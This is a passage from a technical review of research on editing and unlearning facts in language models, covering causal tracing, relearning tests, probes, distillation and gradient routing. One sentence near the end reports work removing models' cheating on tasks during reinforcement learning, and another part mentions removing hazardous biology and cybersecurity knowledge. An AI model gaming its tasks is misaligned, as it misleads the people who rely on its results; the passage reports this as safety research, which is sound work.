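3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the normal output of a few neighboring MLP layers at one token, and see how much of the probability returns.

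If restoring layers 4 to 8 brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.462, those layers would score 0.5, because they would have recovered half of the lost probability. For many facts, the highest scores were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit (4 to 9).

The team then used ROME to write a false answer into each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Edits were no more successful where tracing had located the fact. The correlation between tracing scores and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to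 only 94.8%.

These percentages are less striking than they look, because nearly every edit succeeds except in the last layer, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

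*Does Localization Inform Editing?* suggests that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This would explain the ROME results without duplicate copies of the fact, since a new answer only has to outweigh the old one.

The erasure experiment seems closer to unlearning, but it measured only whether the right answer became less likely. An edit to layer 20 can do this by suppressing "Spain" when the prompt asks where the Autonomous University of Madrid is, regardless of which layer supplies that answer. So the results show that tracing is a poor guide to where a model's answer can be changed. Testing whether it is also a poor guide to where a fact can be removed would require checking whether the fact comes back.

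### Editing the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues made that check in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They compared edits to the MLP layers that do the lookup with edits to components chosen by output tracing, their name for methods that rank components by effect on the final answer. These methods included causal tracing and a faster approximation of it, attribution patching.

Most experiments used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, the team trained simple classifiers called probes to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors after each layer. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

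In the main task, the model had to learn a wrong sport for 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes and keep the right one for the rest. Training could change only the selected components, and the lookup and output-traced sets had the same number of parameters. All the edits worked about equally well on prompts worded like those in training. But on multiple-choice questions, the lookup edits gave the new answer more often than any other edit, by over 40%.

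A related task, in which the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player, shows how much can survive in another format. The table gives the share of those players for whom the model still answered "basketball":

| Weights that training could change | Unfinished sentences, as in training | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| All weights | 0% | 19.6% |
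| All MLP layers | 0% | 27.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |

The fourth row is what we would expect if a route was inactive during training or relied on weights that training could not change. The second row supports the latter explanation, because the same kind of training removed most of the multiple-choice answers when it could change every weight. The two formats must therefore share much of their route.

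However, a model can score well on this task by never answering "basketball", since none of the athletes whose sports it must retain plays it. With four options, random guessing would produce "basketball" about a quarter of the time, so 11% suggests that the model avoided the word. This shortcut doesn't work when the task is to change the sports of randomly chosen athletes.

For the randomly chosen athletes, Guo and colleagues used the relearning test of Deeb and Roger. They retrained each edited model for 20 steps on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten answers after edits chosen by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits.

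Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so a score of 20% suggests that the models still tended to give the false sport they had learned. It doesn't show that they had lost all trace of the true one. The test groups were also small, at 8 or 32 athletes. In the full comparison, training all the weights, all the MLP layers or even a random selection of components resisted relearning nearly as well as training the lookup layers. The experiment is therefore better evidence against editing output-traced components than for editing the lookup layers in particular.

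Two of the other tasks gave no usable relearning result, for opposite reasons. When the models had learned to answer "golf" for every player of one sport, retraining on half of the players brought back 100% of the answers for the rest, regardless of the edit method. These players shared the same original answer, so retraining on half of them taught the models the answer for the others. With CounterFact facts, edited either together or in four batches of 16, no model recovered more than 7%. Guo and colleagues conclude that relearning was too weak a test for these facts. Their multiple-choice results support this. Models edited at output-traced components gave the original CounterFact answers more often than models with lookup edits, although the two recovered similar amounts in relearning, so a fact that doesn't return after a little retraining may still be in the weights.

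### Reading the old fact after an edit

Guo and colleagues also trained probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied the probes to those whose sports they had. After output-traced edits, the probes still predicted the true sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy, even though the model now gave a different answer.

For some of the edits, the high accuracy was inevitable. In Gemma-7B, both tracing methods mostly picked late MLP layers. The layers before the first edited component keep their weights, so they produce the same vectors from the same prompt. The high accuracy isn't a sign of self-repair or a second copy, but it does show directly that an edit can change the answer and leave the store intact.

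After lookup edits, the probes detected the new sport in early layers, and their accuracy for the true sport mostly fell steadily toward zero through the rest of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of these models, the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found ended at layer 14 on average, well past the edited layers. If an unedited layer at that depth had loaded the true sport from a second copy, the probes' accuracy for it should have risen again.

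The probes detected no active second copy of an athlete's sport. A dormant copy could still exist, because the edited layers supplied a false sport, and a backup that activates only when no sport is present would have stayed inactive. A better test would delete an athlete's sport without replacing it and then look for the true sport in later layers.

Another experiment checked which weights an edit tends to change. Guo and colleagues trained a mask that edits CounterFact answers by setting about 6 million weights to zero, and counted where those weights were:

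| Where the mask could act | Extraction heads zeroed | Extraction MLP weights zeroed | Lookup MLP weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.3% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Components chosen by attribution patching | 0.60% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Components chosen by causal tracing | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.13% |

The first two rows fit the prediction that training changes readers more than stores, and the heads are the main reason they do. The last row barely fits it. Guo and colleagues argue that output-traced edits are weak because these edits focus on extraction, but this measurement gives little support to that explanation in the case of causal tracing.

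### Widening the set of training prompts

If facts survive unlearning because some routes are inactive during training, adding prompts that activate those routes should help remove them. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) tests a method based on this idea. The paper uses the term "support routes", but its graph connects training examples, not parts of a model. Suppose a company wants its model to forget the price of a planned acquisition, which is stated in one document. A second document may give the same figure as the company's largest investment of the year, and unlearning only the first would leave the second untouched.

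The method links two examples if they share names, relations or values, have similar meanings, or would push the model's final layer in similar directions during training. It then spreads a score outward from the examples the user wants the model to forget. It trains against those examples and, less strongly, against their highest-scoring neighbors. To test this, the researchers asked for each fact in several ways, including paraphrases, aliases and reversed relations. They counted an answer as a leak if its meaning was close enough to the target. The comparison model used the same loss but trained only against the original examples.

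| Share of test prompts that leaked | Original examples only | With neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, fictional authors, whole answers | 93.3% | 46.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium, fictional authors, parts of answers | 100% | 81.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium, linked facts, whole answers | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fictional authors, whole answers | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fictional authors, parts of answers | 94.3% | 87.0% |

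Leakage fell most, by about 80 percentage points, for whole answers in Llama-3.2-3B. For the fictional authors in GPT-2 Medium, it fell for every type of test prompt. Forgetting one detail while keeping the rest of the answer was much harder, and most of those details still leaked.

Broader damage alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because GPT-2 Medium also answered questions about the authors it should remember slightly better than the comparison model did. It's less clear whether the extra examples activated further stores or trained the same readers to suppress a wider range of prompts. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how easily someone can reach a fact, which doesn't establish that the fact is gone.

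Changing the prompt can also bring back an answer without retraining. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, applied six unlearning methods to three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To find which tokens an answer depends on, they removed each token of the question in turn and measured how much less likely the answer became. On questions about recent news, the unlearned models depended on much the same tokens as the original model in 69.6% of the cases where they kept the answer, but in only 35.4% of the cases where they lost it.

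Zhang and colleagues then added a short instruction to focus on the words that had mattered to the original model. This recovered 51.2% of the lost answers about news and 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books, averaged over the six methods. They tried many combinations of words for each question, so some recoveries may be lucky guesses. But the instruction contained only words from the question and did not change the weights, so it could not have taught the models the answers. For the remaining recoveries, the fact must have survived unlearning, along with a route to the output that the ordinary question no longer activated. They did not trace this route, so it may lead from the original store.

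### Training against one route and testing another

A more direct experiment would be to train a model against one known route and then test a different one. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with models that accept both sound and text. They paired questions such as "What is the mood of this piece?" with either a recording or a written description of the same music. They first trained the models on both versions, then trained them on wrong answers and measured how far the models' responses moved from the right ones.

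In all four models that Liu and colleagues tested, performance fell further when the music came as text than as sound. In Qwen2-Audio, the similarity between the model's answer and the right one fell by 0.289 with text and 0.235 with sound. They tried several ways to remove this gap, such as freezing some layers or mixing in correct examples, but it remained.

The gap itself reveals little about redundancy. Their experiments with only one kind of input are more useful, because they show how far damage to one route reaches the other. The single-route rows below follow from the gaps and ratios that the paper reports:

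| Inputs used with wrong answers | Fall in similarity, sound | Fall in similarity, text | Fall in log-probability, sound | Fall in log-probability, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Sound only | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

Training on text alone harmed the model's written answers about recordings nearly as much as training on both text and recordings. This would make sense if the text and sound routes share a late component. However, text-only training lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.52 for text and by only 0.07 for recordings, so much of the sound route's support for the right answer survived even though the written answers had changed.

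However, this is weak evidence about stored facts. The test recordings were not in the training data, so the models had to get the answer from the recording or the description, much as GPT-2 Small gets "Mary" from the prompt in the indirect-object task. A similar experiment on stored facts would train a model against "German" in one kind of prompt, then measure the word's log-probability in other kinds and check whether the model says it.

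### Facts that resist unlearning

Some facts are harder to unlearn than others, and redundant storage is one possible reason. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to use the circuits that produce facts to predict which ones would be hard to unlearn. Their main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B and questions about fictional authors.

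They first ran unlearning and picked out the examples that it removed most easily and those that it removed least. They then went back to the original model and found the circuit, here a set of connections between components, for each of the two groups. Any other example gets a difficulty score from how closely its circuit resembles these two reference circuits:

difficulty = (1 − similarity to easy) / [(1 − similarity to easy) + (1 − similarity to hard)]

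For instance, an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the easy circuit and 0.7 to the hard one scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, which makes it fairly easy.

The difficulty scores predicted how hard examples were to unlearn. The researchers measured unlearning efficacy as 100 minus the percentage overlap between the model's answers and the ones it should forget. Averaged over four unlearning methods, efficacy was 57.8 for the standard set of examples, 61.1 for a set with low difficulty scores and 43.7 for a set with high scores, which is 14.1 points below the standard set. For individual methods, this gap ranged from 10.2 to 18.3 points.

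The circuits for easy examples relied more on connections between early MLP layers, while those for hard examples relied more on connections in deeper layers and on direct connections to the output. The easy circuits reused a small number of connections, while the hard circuits spread their use over many. Cheng and colleagues describe this wider spread as consistent with redundant representations.

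That pattern could arise even if no single fact is stored redundantly. The researchers counted how often each connection appeared across the circuits of different examples. Suppose three hard facts each depend on a different connection, while three easy facts all depend on the same one. The hard group's use of connections is more spread out, even though none of its facts has a backup connection. The easy group may be easier to unlearn only because damaging the shared connection affects all three facts.

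The choice of reference circuits also limits what the result can show. The researchers selected the groups by how unlearning had turned out, so the circuits could reflect anything that makes a fact hard to unlearn, such as redundancy or a close connection to facts the model has to keep. Unlearning the hard set did more damage to retained answers (64.3 against 66.7 for the standard set), which fits the second explanation. The selection isn't entirely circular, because a score based on one unlearning method also predicted difficulty for others, but the score doesn't identify what causes the difficulty.

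The researchers also measured the circuits in the intact model, where a dormant backup would be almost invisible, so the circuits contain connections that were already active. Each connection might be sufficient for the answer, or all of them might be necessary, in which case a spread-out circuit would be easier to break. The differences between the groups are modest. The paper lists the connection from MLP layer 6 to layer 12 as unique to the hard circuit, but it appears in 30.6% of hard examples and 13.3% of easy ones.

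A researcher could test whether hard facts are stored redundantly by comparing them with easy ones. The researcher would disable parts of each fact's circuit one at a time and then together, as Chen, Cao and colleagues did with groups of neurons.

### Pruned neurons and relearned concepts

Relearning tests are the most common way to look for surviving knowledge, but a result from smaller models shows that they are easy to overinterpret. Lo, Cohen and Barez (*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, 2024) trained DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to label the names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models.

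DistilBERT's F1 score for all kinds of names fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the pruning. Retraining for two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. Before the pruning, neurons that responded to place names were most common in the last layer, at 22% of its neurons. Afterward they were most common in layer 4, in the middle of the network, at 20%. Some shift was to be expected, since the pruning had removed the most responsive neurons. Many of the neurons that took on place names had responded to related words before. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", among other words, also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" after retraining.

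The models may have relearned the concept rather than recovered it from a backup, because the retraining used the same labeled data as the original training. The English part of that data alone marks 7,140 place names, and the related neurons could have been a convenient starting point for learning from those labels. The pruned neurons also may not have been the essential ones in every model. In DistilGPT2, removing them lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The results of Lo and colleagues show that a model can rebuild a concept in other neurons, but not that those neurons held a copy before the retraining.

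### How to read a relearning test

Deeb and Roger's test retrains a model on some facts and tests it on other, independent ones, so the retraining doesn't teach the model the answers. This makes it a good way to check whether unlearning removed the facts, though it is a poor way to count how many copies of each fact the model stores.

For example, retraining on Merkel's mother tongue could restore an unlearned fact about another person's mother tongue. The two facts are presumably stored separately but retrieved by some of the same components, such as attention heads that extract languages. If unlearning had suppressed those heads, a few steps of retraining on Merkel would restore them, and they could then retrieve every other language that is still stored. The second fact would return quickly because its only store had never changed. Guo and colleagues also describe relearning as repairing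 the original mechanisms.

A model with two stores could give the same result. Unlearning might destroy one store and suppress the components that read from the other. Retraining would restore those components, and the model would recover the fact just as quickly from the second store. Measuring the speed of recovery or the share of facts recovered would not distinguish these cases.

Another ablation after the retraining could. The researcher would disable the components that held the original store, at the subject's tokens, and ask again:

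| State of the model after unlearning | Why the fact returns | Answer after the original store is disabled |
|---|---|---|
| One store intact, its readers suppressed | Retraining repairs the readers | Lost |
| First store destroyed, second intact, readers suppressed | Retraining repairs the second store's readers | Survives |
| No store left, and the retraining data includes the fact | The model learns it again | Depends on where the model stores it this time |

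If the ablation removes whole layers, it may also destroy the model's representation of the subject, which the model needs to retrieve the fact from the second store. The researcher should therefore check that the model can still answer other questions about the same person. None of the relearning experiments described here includes this last ablation, so a recovery rate such as 63% shows that an edit left facts behind, but not how many copies of each there were.

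## Training methods that avoid searching for every copy

An unlearning edit has to reach every copy of a fact, and no practical search can guarantee that it has found them all. Two training methods avoid this search. Distillation after unlearning trains new weights on the unlearned model's outputs and discards the old weights. Gradient routing directs chosen knowledge into designated weights during the original training, so that a developer can delete those weights later.

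Both methods can test whether a model stores facts redundantly. If unlearned facts return because copies survive in the weights, a model built without those copies should learn the facts about as slowly as a model that never saw them.

### Distillation into fresh weights

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities for the next token. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether the student's starting weights matter if its outputs end up the same. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. The teacher had the same design but was trained only on the English. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and another from random weights. Both trained on English and Korean text until their outputs nearly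 matched the teacher's.

The researchers then retrained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student with the old weights regained Korean quickly, while the student with fresh weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. The result was the same for models made to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore behave almost identically, even on the forgotten material, while their weights retain very different amounts of it.

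A developer who already had such a teacher would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. Distillation slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods they used, in some cases almost to the pace of a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from a poor arithmetic teacher, which solved only 62% of addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

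Distillation doesn't transfer a copy of a fact that never affects the teacher's outputs on the training texts. Suppose two teachers give the same probabilities on every training text, but one also has a dormant store of "German". If their students start from the same weights and are trained on the same texts, they will end up identical, because they learn only from those probabilities.

However, a suppressed answer can still be more likely than the alternatives. If unlearning has lowered "German" to 2% while other languages are at 0.01%, the student can learn that difference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studies a related effect, where a student picks up a teacher's preferences from outputs that seem unrelated to them. This can happen even when the two models differ in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. The experiments concern preferences,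 not facts, but they suggest that an unlearned model's outputs may contain more information than its answers show.

### Damaging the old weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried starting it from a damaged version of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the knowledge to keep or has gone through the pretraining data once. Distillation repairs what the teacher's outputs depend on, so a dormant store should stay damaged.

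Larger values of α slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for the repair. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The number of copies can't be inferred from the gradual improvement, because a language consists of many separate items that could each fail at a different α.

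The results were less clear for removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from a standard model, Gemma-2-2B. Distillation again slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

More recent work has distilled into larger students that were already trained, rather than starting them afresh. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary trained models of up to 8 billion parameters as students. Their teachers were small models whose developers had filtered or rewritten unsafe text before pretraining. In a 1.7-billion-parameter student, later fine-tuning on math problems raised the success rate of attacks by 5 percentage points, compared with 11.6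 points after standard safety training. The researchers also applied the method to unlearning in Zephyr-7B, but again tested robustness by fine-tuning on math, which is a weak test for surviving knowledge. Lee and colleagues' bilingual student also matched a clean teacher, and its old knowledge showed up only when they retrained it on Korean.

### Steering knowledge into marked weights

Gradient routing changes which weights learn from which examples. During training, a network works backward from its error to calculate a gradient for each component. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply these gradients by a mask m that depends on the training example:

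routed gradient at v = Σ m(v, u) × routed gradient at u × ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over every component u that uses the output of component v. If every m is 1, this is ordinary training. If m is 0 for a connection, no learning signal passes back along it. The masks affect what the model learns from the example, but not its predictions on it.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and used a method called gradient routing to try to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands. They added extra neurons and directed learning from selected words in the forest stories into those neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories. They then retrained it on 64 of the forest stories. When every forest story was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data limited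 relearning best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing limited relearning better than filtering did, but it also harmed the model's performance on the other stories more.

They also trained a 700-million-parameter model, steering what it learned from 20 virology-related words into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first harmed performance on ordinary web text even more than on hazardous biology texts. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology examples, the loss (the model's prediction error) was still 0.182 higher than before on biology, but only 0.032 higher on web text. The gap hardly changed when the researchers excluded the 20 words from the calculation, so the neurons had held more than knowledge of those words.

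A later form, selective gradient masking, applies a simpler rule to each weight. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, mark a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treat each example according to its label:

| Label of the example | Marked weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge to forget | Active | Marked weights only |
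| Knowledge to keep | Set to zero | Unmarked weights only |
| No label | Active | All weights |

For an example the model should forget, training computes all gradients as usual and then sets those of the unmarked weights to zero. The earlier method masked the gradients of neurons' outputs, which still let some unmarked weights learn from such examples. The method in the second row of the table trains the model to work without the marked weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end.

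Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia this way, with biology as the knowledge to forget. They then retrained it on a mixture of biology and other articles, and counted the steps until it knew biology as well as a normally trained model:

| How the developer removed biology | Retraining steps | Biology tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after normal training | 50 | 13 million |
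| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking made training on general knowledge about 5–6% less efficient and left the model slightly weaker overall, which could itself slow relearning. To check this, the researchers stopped training filtered models early, at the same level of general knowledge, and then retrained them. In the later stages, the masked model relearned at the same pace as an equally weak model trained without biology articles. General weakness may therefore explain the masked model's small lead over that kind of filtering, but the sevenfold gap between masking and ordinary unlearning is much too large to explain this way.

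### Examples that nobody labeled

Very little knowledge leaked into the unmarked weights in a test by Shilov and colleagues, although those weights were free to learn a second copy from unlabeled texts. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to forget, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After they deleted the marked weights, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

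Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. The labeled examples build useful features in the marked weights, and these features also reduce the error on unlabeled examples, leaving little for other weights to learn. Ordinary training raises the right word's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the marked weights already bring "Dodoma" to a probability of 0.95, the training signal to every other weight is proportional to 0.05. Without the marked weights, at a probability of 0.05, it would be proportional to 0.95, or 19 times as strong. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish text mostly updated the marked weights, which fits this account.

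The explanation depends on the marked weights being active when the model sees unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design with two MLPs in every layer, one for forest stories and one for other stories, only one of which runs at a time. Unlabeled forest stories went to the MLP for other stories, which had to learn them without the forest MLP. When the researchers switched all stories to the MLP for other stories, the model predicted forest stories better than before, unless every forest story had been labeled. This is fairly clear evidence that training stored similar knowledge twice, although much of what the two MLPs shared must have been ordinary English.

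The same reasoning applies to normal training. Once one store reliably supplies a fact, little error remains to train a second. But two stores can still develop together while neither is good enough alone, and a second can form in contexts where the first is inactive or comes too late to help. The two-step questions that Johnston and colleagues studied provide such a context because they can require the same fact at two depths in the model.

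A partial second copy can also fade during training. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reserves certain neurons for memorizing stories repeated in the training data. A normally trained model predicted these stories almost perfectly. In the model with reserved neurons, switching those neurons off raised the loss on the stories to about 66% of the loss of a model that had never memorized them, so the remaining, shared neurons seem to have held some of the memorized text too. Late in training, the loss with the reserved neurons off began to rise, which suggests that further training was removing the text from the shared neurons.

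### Results at larger scale

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is the largest pretraining test of gradient routing so far, with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each layer had a small extra MLP for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module, and sometimes trained the shared weights too (in half of the batches for the 800-million-parameter model). Although the shared weights could therefore have learned the subjects as well, deleting a module removed its subject about as thoroughly as filtering the training data did.

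They express a model's knowledge of a subject as the fraction of normal training that would give the same loss. At 1, the model knows the subject as well as a normally trained one. The score of a filtered model doesn't fall to zero, since general knowledge of English helps with any text. In a small model trained on children's stories, the scores for the removed topics were:

| Method | After removal | After retraining on the removed topics |
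|---|---|---|
| Deleting the modules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering the data | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.84 | 0.98 |

When Roland and colleagues labeled only half the data for the 800-million-parameter model, the score for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. They too suggest absorption as the reason, but say they have not tested it directly.

Removal was more complete and recovery slower in larger models, both with modules and with filtering. The slower recovery is partly due to the experimental design, because the retraining data stayed at about half a million tokens while the original training data grew. Each result for the 2- and 5-billion-parameter models comes from a single run.

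Researchers have applied gradient routing to larger models only after pretraining. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but to remove cheating on tasks rather than to remove knowledge. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) deals more directly with single facts. As Roland and colleagues describe it, the method assigns many individual facts to sparse sets of weights, at one model size. Those facts also train the shared weights, so the method relies more heavily on absorption to keep a second copy from forming there.

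### Subtracting a fact from an additive memory

Deleting a fact would be much simpler if a model kept its facts in a plain sum. Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, built a memory of this kind, called a notebook, and attached it to a small language model that reads text byte by byte. Leaving aside how strongly the model writes each item, the memory is a single vector:

memory = key₁ ⊛ value₁ + key₂ ⊛ value₂ + …

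The operation ⊛ combines a key vector and a value vector into one vector, and the key can later be used to recover an approximation of the value. The keys are fixed and depend only on the text, so anyone who has the text can recompute what a fact added to the memory and subtract it.

In the test, the model read five facts in a 512-byte passage and had to recall them. Subtracting one fact from the memory reduced recall of that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance, while recall of the other four was 84.1%. The method worked equally well on passages four times as long. Fountzoulas also read the erased fact's entry from the memory without using the rest of the model, and recall was again at chance. In a similar task, the model scored about 4% without its memory, so it had no other usable store of the facts.

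But these facts come from the passage the model has just read, like "Mary" in the indirect-object task, not from training. If a passage stated a fact twice, the memory would hold two entries, and a developer could find both statements in the text and subtract their entries. Ordinary weights have no separate term to subtract, because the change a training text makes to them depends on everything the model learned before, and later texts change the same weights again.

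### What slower relearning shows about ordinary models

Models built without hidden copies relearn slowly, as the hidden-copy account predicts. But besides spare copies of Korean, Lee and colleagues' fresh student also lacked the main store, the components that read from it, and useful vectors for Korean words, all of which the other student had inherited. The two students would have differed in the same way even if the bilingual model had stored everything exactly once and training had only suppressed it. The comparison therefore distinguishes suppression from removal, but it can't show whether the model stored more than one copy.

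Relearning times are even harder to interpret because a model may also have lost the background knowledge it needs to relearn a fact. These experiments removed a language, a kind of arithmetic or a whole field of science, then retrained the model on the same material. A model without any biology has to learn what an enzyme is before it can learn facts about particular enzymes, so it would relearn slowly even if redundancy had no effect. General damage to the model can also slow relearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that measuring how far an unlearning method moves the weights isn't enough to distinguish selective removal from random changes or harm to other knowledge. Lee and colleagues partly control for general damage by repairing each student to nearly the teacher's level on the knowledge it should keep.

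Researchers could avoid some of these problems by distilling a model that has unlearned a set of unrelated facts, then giving the student Deeb and Roger's relearning test. If the student did no better than guessing on the facts left out of the retraining, it probably had not learned those facts from the unlearned model's outputs. This would not show how many copies of each fact the original model had.

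Researchers could use gradient routing to build models that store each fact in a known number of copies. They could train one model to store a set of invented facts in a single marked group of neurons, and another to store the same facts in two groups, with each group switched off while the other learns. The DEMix result suggests that the second model would end up with two working stores. Researchers could then run the ablation and relearning tests on both models to see which tests, if any, can distinguish one copy from two.
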